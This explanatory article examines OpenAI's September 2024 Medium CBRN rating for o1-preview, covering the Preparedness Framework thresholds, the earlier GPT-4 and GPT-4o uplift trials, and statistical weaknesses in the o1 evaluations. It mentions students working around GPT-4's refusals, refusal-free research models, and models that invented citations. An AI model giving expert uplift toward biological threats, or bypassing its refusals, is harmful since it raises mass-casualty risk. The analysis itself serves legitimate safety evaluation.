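# OpenAI's Medium rating of o1-preview for chemical and biological weapons risk, September 2024

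## The rating and the scale it was made on

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released two language models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The same day it published an assessment of whether they could help someone create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threat, and rated both models Medium. Medium is the second of four levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical) in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for rating and managing catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI had not rated any earlier model above Low for CBRN. It judged that the models could help an expert plan how to reproduce an existing biological threat, but could not enable a non-expert to create one.

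The two models were the first in a series that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. They write out a "chain of thought" in which they break a problem into steps, try an approach and drop it if it fails. OpenAI taught them to do this by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The company reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that performance rose with more of that training and with more time to think about each question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology, o1-preview got 73.3% right on a single try, against 50.6% for the older GPT-4o. The gain was very uneven, with scores rising from 59.5% to 89.4% in physics, from 40.2% to 59.9% in chemistry, and only from 61.6% to 65.9% in biology. These are academic questions, not questions about weapons, but most of the CBRN testing was based on biology, the science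 in which the new models had gained least.

ChatGPT Plus and Team subscribers got both o1-preview (limited to 30 messages a week) and o1-mini (50 a week) on the first day. Developers in one of OpenAI's usage tiers also got both models that day. OpenAI (2024), in *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview*, described o1-mini as faster and 80% cheaper than o1-preview, good at code but limited in broad world knowledge. Neither model could browse the web or accept uploaded files at launch.

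### What OpenAI concluded

In the *OpenAI o1 System Card*, its report on the models' testing and safeguards, OpenAI (2024) stated that o1-preview and o1-mini "can help experts with the operational planning of ...", and that this met the Medium threshold. OpenAI considered the added risk small because such experts already know a great deal, but said the capability might be an early sign of what later models would do. It also said the models do not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because doing so takes hands-on laboratory skills "that the models cannot replace".

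The first sentence reports test results, while the third is mostly an argument about what making a weapon requires. Someone could accept every score in the card and still doubt that argument.

OpenAI gave the rating for CBRN as a whole, but the finding is about biology. The company said it concentrated on biological threats because they have the lowest barriers to entry of the catastrophic risks in this category. The help it found was with planning, and nobody in these tests made anything.

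### The four levels

OpenAI had published the scale nine months earlier, on 18 December 2023, in a document marked "Beta". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers catastrophic risk, by which the company meant hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death for many people. It has four risk categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. Each category has its own definitions of Low, Medium, High and Critical, with a reason for drawing each line where it is. For CBRN they come to this:

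| Level | What the model does | OpenAI's reason for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives information about as useful as textbooks and search engines | Little changes, because those resources already exist |
| Medium | Gives existing experts in advanced CBRN-related fields meaningfully better help toward creating a known threat, for example tacit knowledge or supplier information | People may learn critical facts faster, or get more flexible explanations of the steps, but experts already have expertise and a reputation, which limits the risk |
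| High | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or gives meaningfully better help that lets anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a threat | Even a weak novel threat is an early sign of catastrophic ones, against which vaccines and other defences are weak or missing; opening the field to people with basic training is a major increase in access |
| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or lets anyone at all create a known one, or, once connected to equipment, completes the whole process without human intervention | A novel agent that spreads easily and kills often could cause millions of deaths; access could widen no further; automation would permit attacks on an unprecedented scale |

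("Tacit knowledge" here means practical know-how that people learn by doing, or from colleagues, and seldom write down.)

A model's rating on this scale rises as its users need less training, from expert to student to anybody, or as the threats they can make with it go from known to novel to highly dangerous and novel. Critical adds a third route, in which the model does the work itself and the user's training no longer matters. A model can reach High or Critical by any one route. A rating below High therefore required both that o1-preview not enable people with basic training to make a threat and that it not enable experts to make a novel one. OpenAI's three sentences on the September 2024 finding address only the first condition.

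The distinction between Low and Medium depends mostly on the word "meaningfully". For cybersecurity, OpenAI gave a numerical example of Medium, in which an operator saves more than half the time on key tasks. The CBRN definitions have no comparable example, so how much better an expert has to do before the help is meaningful is a matter of judgement.

The definition does at least specify what to compare the model with. Researchers use the term uplift for how much better people do a task with a model than with the resources they already had, such as the internet. OpenAI made measuring uplift a design principle of its January 2024 study of GPT-4, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. In a hypothetical example, if experts score 6 out of 10 on a planning task with a search engine and 7 with a search engine plus a model, the uplift is one point. If they score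 6 both times, the uplift is zero, however alarming the model's answers look. A model that recites dangerous facts from a public textbook is therefore Low on this scale, and a transcript of a chatbot discussing pathogens is weak evidence of its rating.

Creating a biological threat is too large a task for a single test, so OpenAI divided the process into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Biosecurity specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote a research task for each stage in the January GPT-4 study, and the firm later helped design the long written questions that OpenAI put to the o1 models. Dividing the process lets testers see where a model helps, but the scale's levels are about creating a threat, while the tests cover only parts of the job. Neither the framework's CBRN definitions nor the biology section of the o1 card contains a rule for how many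 stages a model must help with before it counts as helping to create a threat. OpenAI cautioned in the January study that access to information is not enough to create a biological threat.

### Four people on the scale

If a new model gives someone the extra help they need to create a known biological threat, its risk level depends on who that person is.

The rating depends on whom the model helps to create a biological threat and whether that threat is new. If the model helps a virologist with a doctorate and years of laboratory work to create a known threat, it is rated Medium. If it helps her develop a novel one, it is rated High, or Critical if the novel threat is dangerous enough. The model is also rated High if it would help a first-year student who has just finished introductory biology, and others with the same training, to create a threat. OpenAI used almost the same student as its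 example of basic training. If the model would do as much for anyone, including a layperson who has never taken a biology course, it is rated Critical.

The definitions leave it unclear whether a biology graduate student three years into a doctorate is an "existing expert." She has far more than basic training. But OpenAI's stated reason for the Medium threshold suggests that she isn't quite an expert, because it relies on experts having both significant expertise and a reputation, and she has some expertise but not much of a reputation.

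A model that could help the graduate student but not the first-year student would be rated Medium, since it would surely help the virologist too but would not reach High. Medium therefore covers a good deal more than OpenAI's rationale for it does. Many more people have some graduate training in biology than are established virologists, and "they could more or less do this already" is much less reassuring about the larger group.

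Read literally, the scale has no level for a model that brings the graduate student up to the virologist's level but doesn't help the virologist. Such a model isn't Low, because it is plainly more useful to the graduate student than a search engine. It isn't Medium, because it adds nothing to the ability of existing experts, and it isn't High, because it doesn't help the first-year student enough. The raters would presumably have used common sense, but they could not have determined the level from the text alone.

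OpenAI's examples of how it might run tests have the same gap between students and experts. In the framework's mock scorecard, a template with invented results, the test subjects are "post-PhD professionals" and undergraduates with some coursework in biology. In the January 2024 study, the experts were 50 people with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and the students were 50 people with at least one university-level biology course. The student group turned out to be more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25, so it probably included some people whose training fell between the two levels.

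The o1 finding refers to "non-experts", a term that does not come from the CBRN definitions and that OpenAI did not define in its summary. If it covers everyone short of an expert, including graduate students, OpenAI claimed more than it needed to stay below High on that route. If it covers only people with no scientific training, OpenAI claimed less than it needed, because the test for High is about someone who has taken a course. OpenAI's reason, that the work demands hands-on laboratory skill, applies well to a layperson and nearly as well to a first-year student, but poorly to a graduate student, who may have spent three years acquiring that skill.

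Critics had complained about the other end of the scale before o1 existed. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, called the CBRN thresholds "a bit of a mess" and saw hardly any distance between "anyone" and a student with one introductory course. He argued that with GPT-4 and a digital textbook, a few billion people could get through the relevant parts of that course in six months. He made the same complaint about novel threats, since a model that helps an expert make a weak one could probably help a dedicated expert make a terrible one. He would put each pair at a single level, either High or Critical, and draw a separate line only for full automation. His point about novel threats seems strong. His point about students depends on what the course represents. A chatbot and a textbook can teach someone biology but can't provide supervised lab experience, though one introductory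 course doesn't provide much of that either.

OpenAI described its estimates of the levels and thresholds from Medium to Critical as "speculative", because the empirical study of catastrophic risk from AI had barely begun, and it promised to refine them. The results in the mock scorecard read "X%". thezvi passed on a biologist's complaint that the proposed evaluation process was nonsense, but thought it too harsh, since nobody yet meant the document to be a working protocol. OpenAI has since revised the framework, replacing the scorecard with what it calls Capabilities Reports in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that another rewrite was under way that August. o1-preview's Medium rating was made on the 2023 scale and does not translate directly into the terms of a later version.

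### From test scores to a rating

OpenAI gave each model two ratings per category. The pre-mitigation rating was for a version without the public model's safety training, so that refusals didn't hide what the model could do. OpenAI wanted this version to represent the "worst known case", and planned to include models it had fine-tuned for the misuse in question. The post-mitigation rating was for a version with safeguards in place, such as training to refuse harmful requests. The company used the first rating to decide how tightly to guard a model and what safeguards to build, and the second to decide whether it could release the model.

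In its framework, OpenAI expected that safeguards would usually bring the second rating below the first, but for o1-preview and o1-mini the two ratings were the same in every category. OpenAI explained that its reviewers had set them equal "to err on the side of caution". The released models refused some of the biological questions, consistently so for certain stages, but OpenAI did not lower the second rating for this. The Medium rating is therefore best read as describing what the models could do without safeguards, rather than what an ordinary subscriber could get out of ChatGPT.

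OpenAI's Preparedness team runs the tests. Some of them serve as "indicators", meaning that the team has matched possible results to possible risk levels in advance. When a score reaches an indicator's threshold, or looks likely to, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of people from across the company, studies the data further and then settles on a level. Reaching a threshold therefore triggers a review but does not itself set the rating. The card's biology section gives the models' scores but not the thresholds, so readers can see that o1-preview beat GPT-4o on a given test but not how close either model came to the threshold.

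Under the framework, the advisory group's chair sends each case, with a draft of possible next steps, to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision. The board of directors receives the documents and may reverse the decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, after consulting the board, and can act without the group; OpenAI said explicitly that the group has no power to "filibuster". thezvi welcomed the board's right to overrule but objected that nobody in the chain held a veto. He wanted a risky release to need the agreement of the Preparedness team, the advisory group, leadership and the board, so that the people closest to the evidence could stop it.

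The public record only partly shows how the chain worked for o1. The system card says the Safety Advisory Group "classified" the models, whereas OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published a month earlier, says the group "recommended" a classification. The change of verb may not be significant. The launch announcement mentions board-level review, including by the board's Safety and Security Committee, but does not describe what the reviewers discussed.

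A model's overall risk level is the highest of its four category ratings. OpenAI stated this rule in the GPT-4o card and attributed it to the framework, although the framework says only that a rise in any one category is enough to trigger the company's commitments. The o1 models were rated Low for cybersecurity and model autonomy and Medium for CBRN and persuasion, so they were Medium overall. The Medium rating for CBRN was new, but it did not change the overall level, because the persuasion rating alone would have made the models Medium, as it had for GPT-4o.

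## Earlier trials with people, and why o1-preview was the first rated above Low

OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low for CBRN in August 2024 and o1-preview Medium in September, but it had different kinds of evidence for the two ratings. It had run a randomised trial for GPT-4o, as it had for GPT-4 in January. Each trial compared the scores of people who answered questions about creating a biological threat with a model's help with the scores of people who had only the internet. OpenAI reported no such trial for o1-preview.

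### The GPT-4 study of January 2024

OpenAI let all 50 experts and 50 students use the internet and anything they already knew, and gave a randomly chosen half of each group access to GPT-4 as well. Everyone worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage from ideation to release, in random order. Each task dealt with a different agent and process, so nobody could combine the answers into a plan for one weapon. Participants had five hours under supervision and typically needed about three.

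A virologist from Gryphon Scientific marked the answers without knowing who had used the model, and a second expert checked the marks. The virologist scored accuracy out of 10, based on whether an answer had all the key steps, and also scored completeness, based on whether it had the tacit details needed to carry them out. Answers were also scored for innovation. OpenAI recorded how long each task took and asked participants how hard they found it.

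A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in that part of the task. Matthew Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that someone who made one mistake at the start and got everything else right would score much like someone who got nothing right.

With GPT-4, the experts' mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher than with the internet alone, and the students' was 0.25 points higher. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI warned that this might partly reflect how much people wrote down, because language models produce long, detailed answers, while people searching the web don't note every relevant detail they find. OpenAI found no effect on innovation, time or perceived difficulty.

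The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its refusals. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, against 1% of the experts'. Because the models differed, the study can't show that GPT-4 helped experts more than students, a result that would fit with a later model that helps experts but not non-experts. On two of the five tasks, the students with GPT-4 did about as well as the experts without it. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the groups, partly because its students were so well educated.

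### Whether the gains were real

None of these differences was statistically significant by the standard OpenAI chose. OpenAI ran a separate test for each task, measure and group, and running more tests makes it more likely that at least one will be positive by chance. To account for this, it applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual cut-off by the number of tests. With ten tests, for example, a result only counts if chance would produce it less than 0.5% of the time, instead of the usual 5%.

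OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, because it would not have needed the correction. It did not say whether it meant the difference for experts, students or both.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thought the footnote revealed a flaw in OpenAI's analysis. He argued that the correction is meant to stop researchers from trying dozens of comparisons and reporting the one that worked, but this study had one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate. In his view, OpenAI made a real effect look like no effect by correcting for all the other comparisons.

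Marcus's case is good but incomplete. Total accuracy is the natural thing to test, but OpenAI had five measures and two groups, and the correction for multiple comparisons guards against choosing the most favourable one after seeing the results. Marcus asked for a larger study with a single test chosen in advance, which would settle the question.

Two of his other arguments are weaker. He noted that on all five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and that five coin flips all come up heads only one time in 32. But coin flips are independent, whereas the same 25 people in each group did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to include a few stronger biologists, they could have put it ahead on every task. He also highlighted the formulation task, on which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8, against one of the 25 without it. But if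 the model made no difference and five of the 50 experts were going to reach 8 anyway, at least four of them would be in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

The study doesn't support OpenAI's summary that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift". With 25 people in each half, it could only detect very large effects, as OpenAI acknowledged, and a true effect somewhat bigger than 0.88 points could easily have produced the same scores. Participants given the model also didn't have to use it, and some never did. OpenAI noted that in testing for danger, missing a real effect may do far more harm than a false alarm, which is a good argument against the strict correction it had used.

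A larger sample would have made the result more precise, but OpenAI conceded that it had no good way to decide how much extra access to information would be dangerous. It treated 8 out of 10 as a level of concern. It also found that the half of participants who had only the internet could quickly find step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips. It inferred that would-be attackers were more likely to be held back by a lack of laboratory access or expertise than by a lack of information. The study could not test that, because participants only wrote answers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) later studied the question in a laboratory.

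The RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, published a similar trial in the same month. As Walsh described it, RAND had 15 groups of three people plan a biological attack, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. It found no significant difference in the quality of their plans, none of which looked likely to succeed. Partway through, RAND added a group with long experience of language models, which scored almost twice as high on average as the comparable groups. RAND's researchers took this to mean that who was in a group mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. OpenAI suggested that its own slightly more worrying result might come from using a model that didn't refuse requests, a larger sample, different scoring, and shorter tasks that people did individually.

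### The GPT-4o trial of August 2024

OpenAI's second trial fixed the worst problem with the first by randomly assigning both experts and novices to one of three sources of help: the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse. Because novices could now get the research version too, OpenAI could separate the effect of the model's knowledge from the effect of its refusals. Gryphon Scientific again helped design the questions, which covered the same five stages.

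OpenAI published the results as a single bar chart of pass rates, with separate bars for experts and novices under each kind of help. Luca Righetti, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, read rough values off the chart in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*. By his reading, experts passed 30–50% of the time with the internet, while novices passed 20–30% of the time with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o's help.

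If those values are about right, GPT-4o clearly helped people with these questions, and novices who used it did better than experts who had only the internet. OpenAI doesn't say this in its text, which describes the design in a few sentences and refers readers to the chart for the pass rates. Oddly, the novices also came close to the experts when neither group had a model. Either patient searching helped more than training on these questions, or the novices knew more than one would expect of novices, as the students had in January.

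The card leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge the result:

- how many people took part, and what made someone a novice
- what counted as a pass
- how long participants had, and whether those with a model could also use the internet
- any test of statistical significance

Luck is more likely to produce a large gap between groups when a trial has few participants. Suppose two out of eight novices passed with the internet and five out of eight passed with the model. Luck alone would produce a gap that large in the model's favour about one time in six. With six out of 25 and 15 out of 25, which are nearly the same percentages, it would do so about one time in a hundred.

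OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low for biological threats. The only reason it published was that the model does not advance the ability to create them "sufficient to meet our medium risk threshold". It didn't say where that threshold was, though it said in the same system card that it had registered its thresholds for persuasion in advance.

GPT-4o's Low rating is hard to reconcile with the chart, unless the gains fell between the scale's criteria for experts and those for everyone else. A gain among novices, however large, wouldn't count towards Medium, and it would count towards High only if it let them create a threat, which takes much more than passing a written test. But this explains the rating only if experts gained little, and OpenAI did not make this argument.

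A simpler possibility is that OpenAI did not think better answers to these questions were a meaningful step towards a weapon. That would be reasonable, but a month later it rated o1-preview Medium largely because of the model's answers to long written questions of the same kind, so OpenAI would need to explain what had changed.

### What was first about the rating

o1-preview and o1-mini were the first models that OpenAI rated Medium for CBRN. They were not the first it rated Medium for anything. GPT-4o had already reached "borderline medium" for persuasion before mitigations, which made it Medium overall.

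The persuasion result was borderline. OpenAI compared political articles and chatbots produced with GPT-4o against articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was no more persuasive overall, but it did better than the human writing in three of twelve comparisons, which put it just over the threshold for Medium. Its voice version stayed at Low.

OpenAI's card rates GPT-4o Low under "Biological threats" and in every other category except persuasion, but Medium overall. Some summaries of the card have mixed up the biological and overall ratings. ConductAtlas' *CBRN Frontier Risk Evaluation*, for instance, reports that OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o could help someone make weapons of mass destruction and concluded that the risk was medium. The mistake most likely comes from the overall rating.

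The mix-up would have been easier to make before August, because OpenAI had published so little about its ratings. OpenAI had promised in its 2023 framework to publish a regularly updated scorecard with a level for each category. When it released GPT-4o in May 2024, it stated only that the model did not score above Medium in any of the four categories, so CBRN could have been Low or Medium. In late July it added a "scorecard" to its website that gave only GPT-4o's overall level, Medium. The card of 8 August appears to be the first document in which OpenAI published a rating for each category. The January study of GPT-4 had measured uplift without assigning a risk level.

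o1-preview was the first model rated above Low for CBRN risk, but only one earlier model, GPT-4o, had a published CBRN rating, and that rating was five weeks old. GPT-4 has no published category rating, and readers can't tell how close GPT-4o came to Medium.

### No trial for o1-preview

OpenAI changed its method along with the rating. In the o1 card it reported no randomised comparison of people with and without the model, and no novice participants. Six biology experts spent a week answering questions with o1-preview's help, but there was no control group. Another 44 experts compared the models' written answers with those of experts in the GPT-4o trial who had used only the internet. In the remaining tests the models worked alone.

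This departed from what OpenAI had said in January, when the first design principle of its GPT-4 study was that fully understanding access to information "requires testing with human participants". People can tailor questions to their needs, notice mistakes and ask follow-ups, so their questions will often draw better information from a model than a fixed list would.

Righetti compared two of OpenAI's own results. In the o1 card, GPT-4o working alone scored about 0% on the long written questions, but in the August trial, novices using GPT-4o had passed 50–70% of the time on what seems to have been a similar test. He acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the marking in between, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Still, if a model that scores near zero by itself can more than double a novice's pass rate, its solo score is a poor guide to how much it helps people.

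OpenAI did not explain in the card why it had dropped the trials. It had complained in January that they were expensive because of participants, software and security, and that each repeat exposed a new group of people to sensitive information. The participants' pay can't have been much of an obstacle. Walsh put the rate for experts at $100 an hour, so 50 experts working five hours each would come to $25,000. Vetting, training and supervising them in a secure building and marking their answers would have cost more and taken longer. The worry about spreading information is more serious, although it applied equally to the GPT-4o trial a few months before.

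OpenAI put GPT-4o through most of the new tests alongside the o1 models, so it could show that o1-preview gave better answers than its predecessor. But it could not show how much better people do with o1-preview than with the internet, which is the comparison the definition of Medium calls for. Its evidence for experts was the six volunteers' own accounts of how much the model helped. It had nothing comparable for novices, so it had to base its claim that the models do not enable non-experts on other grounds.

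## Evidence that the models helped experts

OpenAI based its finding that the models helped experts on long written questions about creating biological threats, and ran no controlled trial of o1-preview. It scored the answers the models gave on their own, had specialists compare the models' answers with human experts' answers, and had six biologists answer questions with o1-preview's help. All the results favour o1-preview, but they aren't independent checks, because they all depend on the questions being a good guide to whether someone could make a weapon.

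### The long written questions

OpenAI reported that the pre-mitigation versions of o1-preview and o1-mini did well on acquisition, magnification, formulation and release, often much better than GPT-4o, but poorly on ideation. OpenAI called the gains over GPT-4o "uplifts", although they compare models with each other rather than people with and without a model. It showed the scores only as a bar chart, with each bar averaging 200 trials.

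Averaging over 200 trials removes most of the random variation in a model's answers, but not the effect of which questions were chosen. OpenAI didn't say how many questions there were, but its wording suggests there may have been just one per stage, as in its January 2024 study of GPT-4. If so, a model that happened to answer well about one procedure would look strong on a whole stage.

The models' poor scores on ideation are less reassuring than they seem. OpenAI noted in an appendix that ideation was the only task in the January study on which more than a very few people scored 9 or 10 out of 10. If the later questions were similar, the models did worst on the task where people needed the least help. Reproducing a known threat also requires less ideation than creating a new one.

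The weakness didn't last either. OpenAI was still using the long questions in August 2025, when it released two models that anyone could download. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), versions of these models that didn't refuse requests seemed able to handle all five stages, as did three models from other companies. Only OpenAI's models could browse the web in that test, so browsing can't fully explain the results.

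The marking is a bigger problem, because the main marker was the pre-mitigation version of o1-preview, which marked its own answers along with those of o1-mini and GPT-4o. In January, two human experts had marked the answers, and a model had only provided a third check. OpenAI checked o1-preview's marks against those of one "trusted biosecurity expert", and used the expert's feedback to adjust both the marking scheme and the automatic marker. It didn't publish how often the model and the expert agreed, or say whether it had compared them on new answers after the adjustments. If it hadn't, some of the agreement came from adjusting the marker to match the expert.

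A detailed marking scheme leaves less room for favouritism than asking which answer is better, but it doesn't help much when the model writing the answer and the model marking it make the same mistake. If o1-preview is wrong about a laboratory step, it may include the mistake in its answer and then mark it as correct, while marking GPT-4o down for getting the step right.

GPT-4o's score, which Righetti put at roughly 0% in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, is also hard to explain, because specialists found GPT-4o's answers about as accurate as some of the best that human experts had written. Perhaps the marking was so strict that the human answers would have failed too, or perhaps GPT-4o refused to answer. OpenAI stated that it used a pre-mitigation GPT-4o for the comparisons with experts, but for the long questions it wrote only "GPT-4o". If that was the public version, some of o1-preview's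 lead came from a difference in safety training. In either case, the size of the lead on this test means little, and the specialists' judgements are better evidence.

### Model answers against experts' answers

OpenAI recruited 44 biology specialists with doctorates to compare answers from its models with answers from human experts. In each comparison, a specialist saw one answer of each kind and decided which was more accurate, which was easier to understand, and which procedure would be easier to carry out in a laboratory. The human answers came from the GPT-4o trial of August 2024. OpenAI picked each one at random from the three highest-scoring answers by experts who had used only the internet, and formatted it to control for differences in style.

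The judges made 5,575 comparisons. OpenAI reported these win rates for the pre-mitigation models:

| Criterion | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.5% | 67.4% | 72.4% |
| Understanding | 61.2% | 50.6% | 69.5% |
| Ease of execution | 54.1% | 79.6% | 74.3% |

A win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge preferred the model's answer to the expert's, so 50% means the two did equally well. Judges thought o1-preview's answer was the more accurate one in 72.4% of comparisons. This does not mean that 72.4% of its answers were correct, since the better of two answers can still be wrong. The win rate also doesn't measure how much better the model's answers were, because a model whose answers were always slightly better than the expert's would have a win rate of 100%.

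The judges also assessed the post-mitigation versions of o1-preview and o1-mini, but OpenAI didn't publish overall win rates for them because of the models' refusals.

### How precise the win rates are

OpenAI gave no margins of error and didn't say how many comparisons each model got. If the comparisons were split equally among the five versions (GPT-4o, and o1-preview and o1-mini each with and without safety training), each got 1,115. For a proportion p based on n independent comparisons, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For o1-preview's accuracy this is √(0.724 × 0.276 / 1,115), or about 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so o1-preview's is 69.8% to 75.0%. GPT-4o's is 48.6% to 54.4%, so it could have been slightly less accurate than the experts or slightly more.

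The true uncertainty is larger, because the comparisons were not independent. Each judge made about 127 of them, or roughly 25 per model if they were split equally. A judge who likes long answers, or who has a mistaken idea about some technique, will tend to repeat the same verdict. The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per judge and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person. If m is 25 and ρ is only 0.1, the margin on o1-preview's accuracy grows from 2.6 points to nearly 5.

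The small number of questions could matter more. The 5,575 comparisons divide exactly into 25 groups of 223, which would fit five models and five questions, though this may be a coincidence. With 223 comparisons per question and the same correlation of 0.1, the margin would be about 13 points, and the formula understates the margin when there are only five questions. There may also have been very few human answers. With three for each of five questions, there would be only 15, and each would have been compared with every model about 74 times. One careless mistake by a human expert could then have produced dozens of wins for the models.

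Even with a margin of 13 points, o1-preview's win rate for accuracy would be about 60% or higher. So it probably wrote more accurate answers than these experts, but the difference between 67% and 72% is too small to mean much.

The evidence that o1-preview outperformed GPT-4o is stronger than the evidence that it outperformed the experts. If the same judges compared each model's answers with the same human answers to the same questions, weak human answers would have raised every model's win rate, and a preference for long answers would have helped every model to some extent. It is hard to see how these effects could put o1-preview 21 points ahead of GPT-4o on accuracy.

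### Who the models were beating

The human answers were the best three from their group, which makes the result more impressive. The larger the group, the more this matters, because the best three answers out of fifty are much more select than the best three out of five. OpenAI didn't publish the size of the group.

However, the experts probably didn't have long to write their answers. In the January study, people spent about 20 to 30 minutes on each task. If the August trial was similar, o1-preview's answers beat what a good biologist with a search engine could write in half an hour. A biologist planning an attack could spend months on it, read papers carefully and correct early mistakes. The win rates are good evidence that o1-preview can save an expert some work, but much weaker evidence that it can provide information an expert couldn't find.

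The scores for ease of execution need particular care because the judges only read the procedures, and nobody carried them out. o1-mini scored highest, at 79.6%, even though judges found its answers no easier to understand than the experts' and OpenAI had described it as limited in broad world knowledge. This may be because a procedure looks easier to follow when it has more explicit steps, whether or not the steps are right. Models also tend to write down more than people do, as OpenAI had warned in January, and formatting a human answer doesn't add the details its writer left out.

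A judge's overall preference can also obscure a fatal mistake. A judge comparing two long answers may reasonably prefer the one that gets nine steps out of ten right, even if the error in the tenth would ruin the experiment. The January study's strict marking would have penalized that error.

### Six biologists with a week's access

The third study came closest to real use. Six biologists worked on the long questions over a week with the pre-mitigation o1-preview. They could ask it follow-up questions and didn't have to deal with refusals. OpenAI reported that all six found the model "significantly useful" beyond what the internet offered.

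In a survey afterwards, all six said the model had sped up their search for information. Two said it had helped significantly by providing information they wouldn't have found online, and two said it had helped to organise results and explain technical procedures in plainer terms. The biologists also found it helpful for adapting procedures to new conditions. But they said it often invented citations and struggled with the details of extremely long procedures, and some preferred the internet for narrow questions.

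In its summary of its tests, OpenAI describes this one as measuring how well experts answer the questions with and without the model. But it published only the six biologists' opinions, not their scores.

Opinions about saving time are not always reliable. In January, OpenAI timed its participants and found no evidence that GPT-4 made them faster. o1-preview is a better model, and a week of work leaves more time to save than a half-hour task, so the biologists may well have been right. OpenAI could have checked by comparing their times with those of a similar group working without the model.

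Two biologists got information from the model that they wouldn't have found online, which is the hardest part of the result to interpret. The biologists reported that the model was consistently accurate on subjects they already knew. On other subjects, they would have had to check its claims against sources, and it often made up its sources. Some of the information may have been false, which would explain why they wouldn't have found it online.

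Six people are also too few to say much about experts in general. Even if OpenAI had chosen them at random, two out of six would be compatible with anywhere from 4% to 78% of experts getting such information from the model. Six out of six would be compatible with the claim about speed being true for as few as 54% of experts.

### The repeat in December 2024

OpenAI repeated the comparisons and the six-person study for the full version of o1, released on 5 December 2024. The comparisons had 46 judges this time. OpenAI reported that o1 beat the expert answers 75% of the time on accuracy, 69% on understanding and 80% on ease of execution. It described o1's results as similar to o1-preview's and gave o1 the same Medium rating for the same reasons.

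The December repeat makes it less likely that o1-preview's results were a fluke of one model version. It does little to fix the other weaknesses, since OpenAI again took the human answers from the three best in the August trial. If those answers were hurried, that would have affected both comparisons. OpenAI also didn't say how many of the 46 judges had been among the original 44.

The second group of six biologists largely agreed with the first. All six said o1 sped up their search, and two said it gave them information they wouldn't have found online. They praised its ability to review and synthesise the literature, but it still sometimes made things up and got details wrong. The web version of the card adds that OpenAI ran these tests on a near-final version of o1 and judged that the results also applied to the released version, because later training had mainly improved how it followed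 instructions and formats.

In December, OpenAI cautioned that readers should treat its test results as a lower bound on the risk, which it hadn't said in September. Its reason was that people who used a model for weeks or months might get more out of it than the tests could capture. That is a fair point about the six biologists, who had only a week to learn how to use a new kind of model. It applies less well to the win rates, because hurried human answers could have made the models look better than they were.

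In the same card, every model scored below the expert baseline on two sets of short-answer questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures. These scores contrast with the win rates, which show that judges could prefer a model's long written plan to an expert's.

### From better answers to a Medium rating

A Medium rating requires that a model meaningfully help experts create a known threat. These results support that rating only if the models' good answers would leave experts better informed, and if being better informed would make those experts more able to create a threat.

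It is fairly safe to infer that experts would write better answers with o1-preview than without it. They could copy the model's answers, which the judges usually thought were better than those good experts had written without it, or combine its knowledge with their own. Experts might sometimes trust the model when it was wrong, and a controlled trial would have shown how often, but these mistakes would be unlikely to cancel out the whole advantage.

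OpenAI found that the models help with "operational planning", a phrase that doesn't appear in the framework's definition of Medium. Of the framework's three examples of Medium-level help, only "plans for distribution" is about planning, and it concerns the end of the process, whereas the long questions covered all five stages. "Operational planning" seems to be OpenAI's own summary of several kinds of help. OpenAI published neither the questions nor scores for particular kinds of information, so outsiders can't check which of the examples the models matched.

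Still, the framework's examples are all kinds of information, and none requires the model to improve anyone's hands-on laboratory work. OpenAI's reason for the threshold was faster and more flexible learning, which is close to what the six biologists reported. The survey of them is more relevant on this point than the 5,575 comparisons.

OpenAI had planned from the start to judge experts' ability by what they could write. In its 2023 mock scorecard, which used invented results, OpenAI based a Low rating on professionals with doctorates writing no better instructions with a search engine and a GPT model than with a search engine alone. So OpenAI didn't lower its standard of proof for o1-preview by counting written plans, but it did leave out the comparison between people with and without the model.

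The best argument against the Medium rating comes from OpenAI's conclusion in January that attackers were more likely to lack laboratory access or expertise than information. Many experts have laboratory access as well as expertise. If they can also find the information, a model that writes it out clearly does not obviously make them more capable.

There are two replies to this. One is that finding information takes time, and more people will finish a plan that takes a week than one that takes three months. The other is that the five stages call on different specialities, and a virologist skilled at growing viruses may know little about formulation. A model that is competent at four stages could do work she would otherwise need colleagues for, and recruiting colleagues for such a project is difficult and risky. The second reply seems stronger, but OpenAI didn't say whether the models helped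 people more outside their own specialities.

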